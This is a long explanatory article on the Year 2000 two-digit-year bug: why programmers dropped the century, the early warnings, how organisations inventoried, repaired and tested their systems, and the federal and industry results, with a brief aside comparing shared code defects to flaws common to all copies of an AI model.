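# The Year 2000 computer problem as a precedent for fixing a flaw shared by many systems before it strikes

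## What was the two-digit year flaw, and why did so many systems share it?

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a defect in the way much twentieth-century software handled dates. Programmers stored the year as two digits, such as 85 for 1985, and wrote their programs as if the missing digits were always 19. The year 2000 was therefore stored as 00, which already stood for 1900. Calculations worked while all their dates fell in the same century, but gave wrong answers when one date fell before 2000 and another in 2000 or later. After the rollover on 1 January 2000, when clocks passed from 99 to 00, this would affect almost any calculation that compared the current date with an older one. Governments and companies spent much of the late 1990s finding such software and repairing or replacing it. The rollover caused scattered faults but no general breakdown, and people have disagreed ever since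 about how much the repairs explain that outcome.

### How 00 breaks a calculation

A pension program using two-digit years might calculate ages by subtracting the birth year from the current year. For someone born in 1965, it would calculate 99 minus 65 in 1999 and get 34, which is correct. In 2000 it would calculate 00 minus 65 and get minus 65 instead of 35. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer who became the best-known campaigner on the subject, did the same calculation with his own birth year in University Times' *Year 2000* (1996), an article in the University of Pittsburgh's newspaper, and added that interest calculations would go wrong in the same way. Some programs would stop at a negative age. COBOL, the main language of business software, drops the minus sign if the programmer has declared the result as an unsigned number, so the 35-year-old would be recorded as 65, which is arguably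 worse because the record doesn't look wrong.

The subtraction could fail well before 2000 if a person was old enough. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, tells of Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, who in 1992, at the age of 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds: 92 minus 88 is 4. (Thomas led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international Y2K consulting in the 1990s, so he knows the cases at first hand and also sold the remedy.)

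A stock program treats goods as out of date if their expiry year is smaller than the current year. A tin of meat that arrives in 1988 and keeps until 2000 carries the year 00, which is smaller than 88, so the program rejects it. Thomas repeats, as hearsay, a story that this happened to the British retailer Marks & Spencer in the late 1980s. In an oral history of Y2K from Columbia Engineering, he adds that the shop reordered and the replacement had the same problem. A more damaging version appears in *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a 1985 discussion on the Usenet message boards. A computer centre makes a backup tape on 1 October 1999 and marks it for keeping until 1 February 2000. The next morning the system treats the tape as expired and deletes the file. Both are look-ahead failures, in which a program goes wrong before the rollover because it has to handle a date beyond it. Such failures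 occurred throughout the 1990s, and as late as December 1999 card terminals in British shops were rejecting valid cards for this reason.

Sorting goes wrong because many systems wrote the date as one number in the order year, month, day. The last day of 1999 is 991231 and the next day is 000101. A program that sorts records by date puts the new record before the old one, and a program looking for the latest record picks the old one. Thomas lists an automated radio station in New Zealand that kept playing the 11 p.m. news hour from New Year's Eve because 99 is greater than 00.

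### Other date defects that came due together

Y2K projects also covered several faults that had little to do with two-digit years in files. The most common was in the personal computer's clock. From the mid-1980s, IBM-type PCs kept time while switched off with a small battery-powered chip, which advanced only the last two digits of the year. The century was stored separately, normally as 19, and on many machines nothing changed it at the rollover, so the PC would start up with the year set to 1900. Its operating system, DOS, accepted only years from 1980 to 2099 and reset anything else to 1980. New files then got 1980 dates, sorted to the front of the list and, as Thomas describes it, disappeared from later processing. Setting the date by hand once often fixed this. Some later machines avoided the problem by reading 00 to 79 as 20xx, a technique called windowing that programmers also used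 in repairs. But one version of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC, accepted only the years 1994 to 1999 and reset any other year to 1994, for reasons Thomas never discovered. No other software could override it, so the owner had to replace the BIOS or the whole computer.

The leap-year rule has three steps, and 2000 was the first year since 1600 to need the third. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 is not, unless it is also divisible by 400. Programmers who knew only the first step got 2000 right by accident, while those who knew only the first two left out 29 February. Even a program with the whole rule could fail if it read 00 as 1900, which was not a leap year, as The New York Review of Books pointed out. Some clients insisted on a check for leap-year faults, but Thomas reports that his teams never found a PC with one.

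Programmers also gave some two-digit years a special meaning. A record dated 99 sorts to the end of a file, so they often used 99 to mark the last record. Some used 00 for records that the program should ignore. Once real records had those years, a program might stop reading too early or skip good data. The 99 code would cause trouble in 1999 at the latest.

### Why programmers left out the century

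The practice of writing years with two digits is older than computers. In the Columbia oral history, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at the university, traces it to punched cards, which came into use for storing records in the 1880s. IBM's card, the most popular one, had 80 columns, and each column held roughly one character. A customer's whole record might have to fit on one card, so leaving out the "19" left two more columns for other data. Many early computer databases copied the card layout. Bellovin thinks 82-character records would have been feasible by then, but people weren't planning that far ahead.

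Storage was expensive. According to *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999), a historical essay in Invention & Technology, a company in 1963 paid about $175 a month to lease one megabyte of disk, some 9,000 times the 1999 price after adjusting for inflation. By the essay's estimate, dates made up perhaps 3 percent of all stored data, and dropping the century saved around 1 percent of storage, which was worthwhile at those prices. Programmers weighed this saving against a failure decades away, in software they expected to replace in five to seven years. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who had written programs in the 1960s and 1970s, called himself "one of the culprits" before Congress in 1998. He had been proud of the space he saved and had not expected the programs to last more than a few years.

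So the original choice is easy to defend, but it is harder to justify that people were still writing two-digit years by the early 1980s, when storage, by the essay's figures, cost only about 22 times what it did in 1999. Two-digit years survived partly because new machines had to run old programs. IBM's System/360 of 1964 had room for four-digit years. But Honeywell announced a cheap rival that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401, and IBM, afraid of losing customers, hurried out equipment that let the System/360 run them too, so customers kept their old software and its two-digit years. Programmers also reused old code wherever they could, because code that had run for years was less likely to contain new mistakes.

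COBOL allowed programmers to store years with four digits. A COBOL programmer declares the size of each item in a "picture clause", in which PIC 99 reserves two digits and PIC 9999 reserves four. Robert Bemer, the American computer scientist who created the clause, wrote in about 1997 that the longer form would have prevented the problem. But the shorter form became the usual practice. An IBM spokesman told Taylor, for the January 1999 TIME magazine article *The History and the Hype*, that "the general consensus was that this was the way you programmed".

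Standards bodies made the two-digit year official. In January 1970, American National Standards Committee X3, which handled computing, published *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, a proposal that gave the year as its last two digits but allowed all four where an application needed them. Digital Equipment Corporation later explained the habit partly by such specifications. As a computer maker it had an interest in stressing them, but the documents support its explanation. The federal standard of 1988, the National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange*, made four digits the normal form but still let agencies leave off the century where it was "to be implied". According to *FIPS Announcements* from NIST, the bureau's successor, a version that carried out the government's commitment to four-digit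 years was not issued until November 1998, less than fourteen months before the rollover.

### The early warnings

Bemer had met the problem in the late 1950s, when Mormon genealogists wanted a program that could handle more than one century. According to a timeline in TIME, he and 47 colleagues lobbied for four-digit years from 1960. But in July 1970, while at General Electric, he drafted a company directive that gave the internal machine form of dates as YYMMDD, with two digits for the year. He was concerned there with the order of the parts, since dates that begin with the year are easier to sort.

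Taylor dates Bemer's first published warning to 1971. It appears in a note near the end of *What's the Date?* (1971), a Honeywell Computer Journal article about the order of year, month and day, and advises "extreme caution" with shortened years in machine processing. Hardly anyone responded when Bemer warned more plainly in 1979, "Don't drop the first two digits. The program may well fail from ambiguity."

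De Jager noticed the two-digit year in 1977 or 1978 (his accounts differ), when he was a young computer operator at IBM typing the date into a banking system. His manager told him not to worry, and he mostly didn't for more than a decade. Then on 1 January 1990, an office system at his workplace broke down because it stored the year as a single digit, which went from 9 to 0. He set his own PC to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched it off and waited. When he restarted it, it showed 1984. His article "Doomsday 2000" appeared in the trade magazine Computerworld in 1993, and Congress, the White House and the press took up the subject from about 1995. Taylor suggests that people listened to de Jager and not to Bemer because the date was nearer and de Jager's tone was more alarming. The nearness probably mattered more, because in 1979 the failure lay beyond the expected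 life of any program a manager was responsible for.

### A shared convention and shared code

Most of the affected programs had no code in common. Different people had written them, in different decades and for different machines, but had followed the same habit. De Jager notes that a bank might well have more than 50,000 programs. "There was no one fix", as Bellovin puts it, because each program and database needed its own analysis and repair. The trigger, the condition that turns a dormant defect into a failure, was the same everywhere, but the results varied. One program would produce a negative age, another would delete a tape, and a third would print the wrong year at the top of a page but otherwise work correctly.

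*The Y2K Phenomenon*, a sceptical programmer's essay, points out that much software never stored years as decimal digits, and that the practice was far more likely in COBOL or dBase, a database language, than in C or Pascal. Other ways of storing years had their own problems, though. Some software that counted years from 1900 printed "19" in front of the count, so 2000 appeared as 19100.

A smaller part of Y2K came from copying. Clock chips, BIOSes and packaged products such as Windows 95 shipped in very large numbers, and every copy of a given product carried the same defect. The same was true of embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment such as lifts and pumps, and of the programmable controllers that run factory machinery. Estimates of how many had a fault varied widely. Thomas cites a British government report that put the number of embedded systems worldwide at about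 7 billion and their failure rate in tests at around 5 percent, rising to between 50 and 80 percent for the more sophisticated ones. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers and found that only 83 used dates, and about three of those (4 percent) had a problem.

With copied code, one corrected version can work for every owner, but until they install it, all the copies fail in the same way under the same conditions. AI models are similar in that a company offering one runs many copies of it at once, and every copy has the model's flaws. A condition that triggers a flaw could therefore affect all the copies together.

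### Why a backup of the same design does not help

Engineers protect important equipment by installing a second unit. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given night, and the causes are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if the cause is a date routine that both units contain, the backup fails whenever the main unit does, and the chance of losing both is still one in a thousand. The failure of several systems from one shared cause is called a common-mode failure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, warned in 1999 that redundancy was "no help here", in a passage on industrial controllers that Thomas quotes.

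Buying the backup from another manufacturer would have given only limited protection, because its engineers had probably read the same programming guides and could have written a two-digit year into entirely different code. A way to run the equipment without relying on the date was a surer protection. The Center described an aluminium plant whose control software subtracted the number of the day from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero, which the software could not handle, and the plant shut down with damage to its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control.

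## How were affected systems found and repaired?

Because there was no single fix, each organisation first had to find out which systems it owned and where they handled dates. The US government's standard plan came from *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide with a long checklist, published by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The guide divides the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. All federal agencies followed these phases, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Thomas describes much the same sequence in companies. People called the whole process remediation.

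Awareness meant getting senior managers to take on the problem. GAO told agencies to work out how the flaw could affect their operations, get executives to back a strategy in writing and appoint a programme manager. Without executive backing, computer staff might not get the money and people they needed. During assessment, agencies listed their systems, ranked them and planned what to do with each. Renovation meant repairing, replacing or retiring those systems. In validation, agencies tested their changes. GAO expected this testing to take over a year and perhaps use more than half of the budget. In implementation, agencies returned the changed systems to daily use, often alongside others not yet repaired.

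GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998. But at the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 departments and major agencies had completed their assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the expected federal cost.

### Inventory and ranking

The inventory had to record, for each system, which part of the agency's work depended on it, what machine and programming language it used, which other systems it exchanged data with, who owned it, and whether the source code still existed. It also had to cover equipment outside the computer department, such as telephone switches and building controls. This alone could be a large job. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The owner of such equipment usually had no source code to read, so a natural first step was to ask the manufacturer.

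Few organisations had time to repair everything. GAO advised agencies to separate the systems they had to repair from those they should repair and those that could wait, and to rank them by their importance to the agency's work and by the date they would first fail. Systems that supported a core activity were called mission-critical, and most federal reporting was about these.

Each system's failure date mattered because programs that handled future dates could fail before 2000, which was called a look-ahead failure. IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998), a planning guide for customers, gives the example of a car loan company that might have first encountered a 2000 date in 1995. Its loan system could therefore need repair years before its payroll system, even if payroll mattered more. IBM also suggested grading failures by severity, with a stopped program as the most severe, followed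 by a wrong result and then an annoyance. The order of the first two is debatable, since staff notice at once when a program stops but may act on a wrong result for months.

### Missing source code

Programmers write and change source code, which a program called a compiler turns into the machine code that the computer runs. Machine code is very hard to read or alter. Under GAO's checklist, an agency was to mark a system as "non-repairable" if it had lost the system's source code or documentation. The agency then generally had to replace the system or find a way to correct its dates from outside.

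When organisations took inventory of their systems, many found that their source code no longer matched the program in use. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from the departments of one large British company, and none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. The usual explanation was that programmers had corrected copies in their own directories over the years, had kept no notes, and had since left. If someone repaired the dates in the official copy and compiled it, the old mistakes would come back.

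### Finding the dates in a program

Staff searched the source code for names that suggested a date. IBM supplied a list of dozens, including DOB, EXPIRE, JULIAN and YYMMDD. Software companies sold tools that did the searching and, later, much of the repair. As these tools improved, the cost per line of code fell sharply.

Searching for date fields by name picks up some fields that aren't dates and misses some that are. IBM's list includes MON as a short form of "month", but MON also appears in MONEY. The search would miss a date field named WORK-3. IBM therefore told staff to follow the data as well. If a program copies a birth date into WORK-3, WORK-3 is a date field, and so is any field that later takes its value from WORK-3, including fields in other programs.

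The next step was to decide which of these dates mattered. A two-digit year at the top of a printed page could usually stay, because only people read it. IBM warned against making this exception too freely, because a report that was only printed might later be saved to a file, and another program might then sort it by date.

A repair could also destroy the special meanings that programmers had given to some dates. On IBM mainframes, an expiry date of 31 December 1999 meant that the system should never delete the file. Customers relied on this meaning, so IBM kept it. If a file's normal retention period ended on that day, the MVS operating system moved the expiry date to 1 January 2000 so that the file would not become permanent by accident.

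### Date expansion

NIST's *A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions* groups the repair methods, other than replacing or retiring a system, into three types: expansion, windowing and encoding (which many people called compression). Expansion means storing all four digits of the year in both programs and data. Thomas calls it the best solution because the dates are unambiguous and the software is easy to maintain afterwards.

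Expanding the year to four digits was also expensive, because a longer date changes the layout of every record that contains it. Suppose a record begins with the date 991231, followed by an account number. After expansion it begins with 19991231, and the account number starts two places later. A program that still expects a six-digit date takes 199912 and reads it as year 19, month 99, day 12. Every program that uses the file, including those at other companies, therefore has to change at the same time, and someone has to convert the archives as well.

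The alternative was a bridge, a small program that converts records between the old and new layouts as they pass from one system to another. Bridges let an organisation repair its programs a few at a time, but someone eventually has to remove them. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, a 1998 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, calls deciding when to remove them extremely risky. It advised organisations that had large systems and had not yet started repairs to avoid expansion unless they had no other choice, because it took the longest and gave them the most chances to overlook something. This doesn't really contradict Thomas, who was thinking of the quality of the finished software, whereas a manager starting in 1998 had less than two years left.

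### Windowing

Windowing leaves the stored data unchanged. Wherever a program uses a date, programmers add a few lines of code that work out the century from a cut-off called the pivot year. *Date Compression and Year 2000 Challenges*, another Dr. Dobb's article, points out that people do much the same when they read 07/04/98 as a date in 1998.

With a pivot year of 20, the repaired program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. For a loan that runs from 1998 to 2003, the original program subtracts 98 from 3 and gets minus 95 years, while the repaired program subtracts 1998 from 2003 and gets 5. But if the loan runs until 2020, the repaired program reads the 20 as 1920 and gets minus 78. The repair only postpones the flaw, and some of these 100-year windows did run out in 2020.

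Windowing was cheaper than expansion and simpler to test, because the files kept their layout. It suited organisations that had started late. In May 1999, *Windowing as a Y2K solution*, an article in the trade publication ESJ, called it one of the "more enduring application development Band Aids" for businesses that were still behind.

Windowing had other weaknesses besides working only for a limited time. Programmers still had to find every place where a program used a date, and Thomas says they could easily miss some. Unless they also changed the sorting routines, 1 January 2000 (000101) still came before 31 December 1999 (991231). Two digits can also only distinguish years within a 100-year span, and some records already covered a longer period. With a pivot of 20, a program would treat a hospital patient born in 1915 as a child born in 2015. IBM gives the example of a company that has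 had a customer for more than a century and wants to calculate how long.

A sliding window postpones the expiry by moving the pivot forward one year every year, but old records can change meaning as a result. *Y2.1K Compliance* (Langston, 2000), a programmer's post to a mailing list, gives the example of a stored year of 29, which the system read as 1929 at the time. Once the window had moved far enough, the system would read 29 as 2029. The date "would not become invalid, just wrong", so no error message would reveal the error.

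### Two systems with different pivots

Systems that exchange two-digit dates need the same window. Suppose a bank uses a pivot of 20 and an insurer uses 50, and the bank sends over the record of a customer born in 1935, with the year stored as 35. The bank's system reads this as 1935, but the insurer's reads it as 2035, a birth date in the future. The two systems disagree only about the years from 20 to 49. Each may have passed all of its own tests, and a joint test using only dates from the 1990s would also miss the problem.

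NCUA (1998), the federal regulator of US credit unions, warned in a letter to the institutions it supervised that there was no standard pivot and that suppliers chose whatever suited them. Its example has one program with a fixed pivot of 40 and another with a sliding pivot that starts at 35 in 1998. In 1999 the sliding pivot is 36, so the first program reads 37 as 2037 and the second reads it as 1937. If one continues the calculation, the sliding pivot reaches 40 in 2003, and the programs read every two-digit year the same way, so a test that year would have found no conflict. From 2004 they disagree again, but now the sliding program puts the disputed years in the later century.

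The NCUA told credit unions to record how each program had been repaired, which pivot year it used and whether the pivot moved, and to install bridges between programs whose methods did not match. Following this advice depended on suppliers knowing and disclosing these details. Thomas notes that agreeing on a range of years could require detailed coordination among companies throughout a supply chain.

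### Compression and codes

Compression fits a four-digit year into the space of a two-digit one. On an IBM mainframe, an ordinary character takes up one byte, but a format called packed decimal stores two digits in each byte. The two bytes that used to hold the characters 00 can therefore hold 2000, and the record stays the same length. Programmers can also write a program to recognise whether a date is in the old or the new format, which lets them update programs one by one before anyone converts the data.

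Other schemes replace the year with a code. In an example from NCUA, a letter stands for the century, so A97 means 1997 and B25 means 2025. IBM describes a code that counts the years since 1900 in hexadecimal (base 16), where two digits go up to 255 and so reach 2155.

These methods saved storage and avoided a new record layout, but they required changes to both programs and data. People could not read the stored dates without converting them, which made faults harder to trace. A format that worked on a mainframe also might not work on a PC. The two-digit codes required all the programs that shared a file to change at once. IBM urged caution with compression and described such codes as generally the least desirable approach.

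### Shifting dates by 28 years, or turning back the clock

The calendar nearly always repeats after 28 years. A normal year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a given date falls one weekday later each year, and a leap day adds one more. Over 28 years, with seven leap days, the shift is 35 days, or exactly five weeks. The pattern holds from 1901 to 2099 because 2000 was a leap year. For example, 1972 and 2000 were both leap years that began on a Saturday.

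The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists "year shifting" among ten approaches to the problem. Year shifting subtracts 28 from every year entering a program and adds 28 to every year leaving it. Inside the program, the loan from 1998 to 2003 runs from 70 to 75. It still lasts five years, and its payments fall on the right days of the week. In principle, the conversion can happen outside the program, which makes the method attractive when the source code is missing.

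Subtracting 28 from each year works only for dates from 1928 to 2027. A birth year of 1927 becomes 1899, which the program stores as 99 and reads as 1999. Old files also need converting, either beforehand or record by record as the program reads them. Special values need separate treatment, because a 99 that means "no expiry" would become 71. Holidays that depend on the moon do not follow the 28-year cycle. Easter, for example, fell on 2 April in 1972 and on 23 April in 2000.

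The crudest method was to turn back the system's clock and change nothing else. This cost almost nothing and could be good enough for a heating controller that used the date only to tell weekdays from weekends. If the controller was set to 1972 at the start of 2000, it would not reach its own rollover until the end of 2027. But the method failed as soon as a system compared its clock with a real date. A pension program with its year set to 72 would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 7 instead of 35. Any record it made would carry the wrong year, which could cause errors in every other system that received it. A PC running DOS could not be set to 1972 at all, because DOS rejected years before 1980.

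### Replacement and retirement

Many companies preferred to buy or build a new system. Thomas, who was a consultant at the time, says that suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it was more profitable for them. A new system could also solve the problem of missing source code. But most companies added features, and the projects ran late, as large computer projects often do. Because the deadline could not move, companies cut testing short. Thomas says this led to later failures that the owners rarely described as Y2K problems.

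Some federal agencies repaired an old system while building its replacement, in case the replacement was not ready in time, and so paid for both. This was one reason costs rose, according to *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), a quarterly report to Congress from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that monitored the agencies' work.

Retirement was the cheapest choice if nobody needed the system any more. More often, another system had to take over its work first, and GAO advised agencies not to retire the old system until its replacement had passed its final tests. In May 1999, agencies were retiring only 31 of their 410 unfinished mission-critical systems, while repairing 336 and replacing 43.

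### When was a system finished?

A buyer who asked for a "Y2K compliant" product needed to know what the words meant, and for much of the period there was no agreed answer. Fisher, in *What is Year 2000 Compliance?*, found numerous definitions in use, each different from the others in some respect. The best known in Britain was PD2000-1, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in January 1997. A committee had drafted it with help from companies and public bodies that included BT, the National Health Service and National Westminster Bank, as BSI acknowledged. BSI's *A Definition of Year 2000 Conformity Requirements* requires that dates before, during and after 2000 affect neither the performance nor the functions of a system, and then sets out four rules, which amount to the following:

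1. No value of the current date may interrupt the system's operation.
2. Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever a system stores or exchanges a date, the century must be explicit or must follow from an unambiguous rule.
4. The system must treat 2000 as a leap year.

The third rule allowed windowing, since a pivot year infers the century unambiguously. But two systems can each infer the century unambiguously and still disagree, as the bank and the insurer do, so it was not enough for each to meet the rule on its own. The rule also set no minimum life for a repair, so a window that would run out in 2020 met it as well as a four-digit year did.

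Contracts and audit standards increasingly referred to PD2000-1, although a minister told Parliament in June 1998 that it was "not a standard in the strict sense" but a published document. She also said, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, that BSI was reviewing it because the telecommunications industry had raised questions about its interpretation. A month later another minister confirmed in Hansard that there was still no agreed international standard. IEEE (1999), an international engineering body, published a standard set of Year 2000 terms on 7 October 1999, twelve weeks before the new year. Most organisations had needed to choose a definition and work to it long before then.

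### The federal completion figures

The US government used the definition of Year 2000 compliance in its purchasing rules, which GAO reprinted in its guide. A compliant system had to calculate, compare and sort dates correctly within and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and handle leap years, but only "to the extent that" other technology used with it exchanged correct dates with it. An agency could therefore call a system compliant even if bad data from another system would make it produce wrong results.

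In November 1998 agencies reported that 61 percent of their mission-critical systems were compliant, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. OMB gave figures of 79 percent for February 1999 and 93 percent for 14 May, so the government missed its own March target for finishing. Dorobek's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* describes a November 1999 administration report that gave a figure of 99 percent. Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) covers the OMB report released on 14 December, which gave the figure in its title.

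These percentages are not the share of faulty systems that agencies had repaired. They also count replacements and systems that had been compliant all along. Of the 6,190 mission-critical systems in May 1999, 4,068 had originally needed repair, and 92 percent of those were finished and back in use. (A table in the same OMB report gives 97 percent, but the number of systems still under repair fits the lower figure.)

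Part of the improvement came from taking systems off the list. If the 1,354 systems that were not compliant in February made up 21 percent of the total, the list had about 6,400 systems. By May about 200 of them were gone, presumably because agencies had retired them or no longer considered them critical.

The agencies supplied the figures themselves. From April 1998, OMB required them to use common criteria for declaring a phase complete, as GAO had recommended. By May 1999, OMB reported, all of them were having their results independently checked "to varying degrees". This made the figures more credible than bare assurances, but they still didn't measure how many systems would work. GAO estimated that formal testing finds 80 to 90 percent of software errors and that the rest are discovered in use.

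The last systems to be repaired were mostly in the Defense Department, which had 264 of the 410 still unfinished in May. In November, John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said that fewer than ten federal systems still needed fixing. For most of the military systems, programmers had written the repair but still had to install it at bases or on ships. Koskinen also warned agencies that had finished not to undo their repairs with later changes, and Dorobek reported that many were banning all changes to their systems until well into the new year.

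## How could repairs be tested before the date arrived?

Rare failures are often hard to test for because programmers don't know what triggers them or can't reproduce the trigger. Y2K failures were easier because the trigger was a date, and a computer normally gets the date from a clock that its owner can change. In a clock-forward test, a tester could set the clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, let it run into the new year and see what happened, as de Jager had done with his own PC.

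The test did not require source code, so it worked on lifts and factory controllers as well as on payroll programs. It could reveal date fields that programmers had missed when they searched the code by name. It could also be repeated after a repair. If a system that had failed before now passed, the repair had worked, at least for that date and that data.

Testers had to try several dates, not just the midnight rollover, and run normal work on each. Some PCs showed the wrong year only after someone switched them off and on again, and a program that ran once a month might not show a fault until the end of January. Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000 without the dating game* (1999) recommended testing 29 February 2000 and 31 December 2000, the 366th day of a year that some programs treated as having only 365. It also listed 10 October 2000, when some programs would have to fit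 eight digits (10/10/2000) into a date field for the first time.

On a large shared computer, changing the clock would affect everyone's programs. CFO's *Testing the Code* describes a tool, priced at $10,000 to $30,000, that made old software accept any chosen date as today's. A company could use it to test a repaired program with one date after another.

### What companies found when they moved the clock

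In mid-1997 the car maker Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks there to 31 December 1999. The security system then stopped letting anyone in or out. The time clocks that recorded employees' hours failed, so the company could not have paid them. "We got a lot of surprises," said Robert Eaton, Chrysler's chairman, in a passage that Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center. A search of the company's business software might never have found these faults.

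Thomas reports two more cases at second hand. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. Officials expected nothing to happen, but the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At the Millennium Dome in London, testers set the system clock to 23:55 on 31 December 1999. When the clock reached midnight, so many error messages appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. The staff had to correct the errors in time for a reception at the Dome on the real 31 December.

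These cases show that serious faults existed, but not how common they were, since people are more likely to retell a test that went badly. Kraft's results are more useful for judging how common faults were because the company reported how many controllers it tested. About three of the 832, or roughly 0.4 percent, had a date fault. The faults were in a subtraction routine and in the handling of leap days.

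Only three controllers were faulty, but Kraft classed every controller as critical. If one failed, the company would have to stop the process it controlled, because it could not let food cook unmonitored. It would also have to destroy any food that might not have cooked properly. Kraft could not know which three were faulty until it had checked the others.

### From one program to a chain of organisations

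Most organisations depended on many systems working together, so testing them one by one was not enough. GAO circulated a draft testing guide in June 1998 and published the final version that November. The guide set out five levels of testing. The first, called testing infrastructure, was management preparation. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) explains that it meant allocating staff and money, setting a schedule and writing a plan.

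The other four levels covered progressively larger pieces of software. Unit testing checks one small part, such as a routine that subtracts two dates. Integration testing checks that the parts work together, for example that a pension program correctly uses the age the routine calculates. Acceptance testing checks whether the whole system does what its users need. End-to-end testing covers all the systems that support one activity, including other organisations' systems.

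End-to-end testing mattered because a system could pass every lower-level test and still fail in use, as with the bank and the insurer that used different pivot years.

The Defense Department had 2,038 mission-critical systems and could not test every combination of them. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999), a June report to Congress, explains how the military commands chose what to test. The department had defined almost 500 tasks that the commands had to be able to carry out. The commands selected some of these tasks and identified the smallest set of systems needed for them, which they called a "thin line". The thin line for warning of an attack on North America contained 65 systems.

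GAO's October 1999 report *Defense Computers* describes four end-to-end tests that auditors attended. The organisations taking part in each test had to agree in advance where it would begin and end, what data to use and what would count as a pass. Even in a fairly simple test of whether two systems could still issue and process requests for blood after the rollover, the written instructions left out steps, which the operators had to fill in during the test. GAO considered this unnecessarily risky. A larger test covered 17 of the 53 processes by which the armed services requested and received supplies. None of the four tests had revealed a Y2K defect by the time of GAO's review, although the Defense Department was still analysing some of the results.

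Links between federal, state and local governments were harder to test because, as the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted, it was often unclear who was responsible for them. The committee worried about the agency that ran Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. A fault in its systems, a state's systems or the link between them could send a payment to the wrong person or stop it. In April 1998, GAO recommended that each high-priority activity have one agency responsible for testing it end to end. OMB named lead agencies for 42 programmes in March 1999, only nine months before the rollover, and asked each for a plan, but the plans did not necessarily have to include joint tests.

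Nancy Peters, who sold Y2K services for the contractor CACI, told Nextgov in August 1998 that the guide was well done but that agencies would not "get through all this" before the deadline, and she wanted "innovative shortcuts". Bert Concklin, who headed an association of government contractors, said that agencies would be fools to test with any less discipline. Both represented businesses that stood to gain from the work, but Peters had a point about the schedule, since the Defense Department still had hundreds of end-to-end tests planned or under way in June 1999.

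### The securities industry's joint test

In March and April 1999 the US securities industry jointly tested almost the whole process of buying and selling investments. Brokers, exchanges and the organisations that settle trades set their computers to the same future dates and traded with one another, following scripts that volunteers had written. According to the Securities Industry Association's *More Than 400 Securities Firms to Participate in First-Ever Industrywide Year 2000*, the firms were to simulate 29 December 1999 on 6 March, then 30 December, 31 December and 3 January 2000, the first trading day of the new year, on three later Saturdays. Two further Saturdays were for mutual funds and for options that expired on 22 January.

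Starting on 29 December made sense because US share trades at the time settled three business days after the sale, so a trade made that day would be among the first to settle in 2000. Starting on 3 January would have missed trades made in 1999 and settled in 2000.

The test cost more than $100 million, according to the SEC (1999), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Almost 400 brokers, mutual funds and service companies took part, along with the exchanges. Preliminary figures showed that more than 97 percent of almost 260,000 expected results came out correctly, and the SEC counted only four actual Y2K errors. ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) says that Y2K problems affected 0.02 percent of the transactions, which would be about 52. The two counts are compatible if a single error affected several transactions. In some cases the only problem was a report with 1900 printed on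 it. Up to 3 percent of the results, or as many as 7,800, may have been wrong, so nearly all of these must have had a cause other than Y2K.

At $25 million per error, the test would have been a very poor return if its only aim had been to find faults, but it also showed the industry what it needed to know, which was how many faults were left after earlier repairs and testing. The firms had already made repairs, and 28 of them had taken part in a trial the previous summer. *Notice to Members 99-13* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, also required certain firms to take part in the test and to check their links with individual partners beforehand. The low error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many faults there had been originally.

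### What a test could damage or miss

Testing a system in use by moving its clock forward could do real harm. If a computer centre moved its clock to January 2000 while its backup tapes were connected, the system might treat every tape due to expire in 1999 as out of date and delete files the centre still needed. Setting the clock back would not restore them. Orders or payments made during the test would also carry false dates, and other systems might act on them. GAO told agencies to analyse these risks thoroughly and to protect their systems and data before testing on live equipment.

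Testing a separate copy of a system was safer than testing the original, but the copy might not have the same settings or connections. A factory or power station might not have a copy at all. Chrysler had to stop production at Sterling Heights to run its test.

Nuclear plants could not easily stop just for Y2K work. The NRC (1999), the US nuclear regulator, reviewed the Y2K programmes of 12 utilities and found that some repairs would have to wait until the autumn of 1999, often because of the timing of planned shutdowns. The NRC later listed Unit 3 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania as due to be ready on 31 October, and Unit 2 at Farley in Alabama on 16 December, which left Farley about two weeks to deal with any problems.

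Electricity companies had a similar difficulty with the power grid. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999), David Swanson of the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, described a drill planned for 8 and 9 April 1999. The companies would practise using backup communications and controlling remote substations, but would not change how the grid operated. The drill could test whether staff could cope with a failure, but it could not predict whether a failure would occur.

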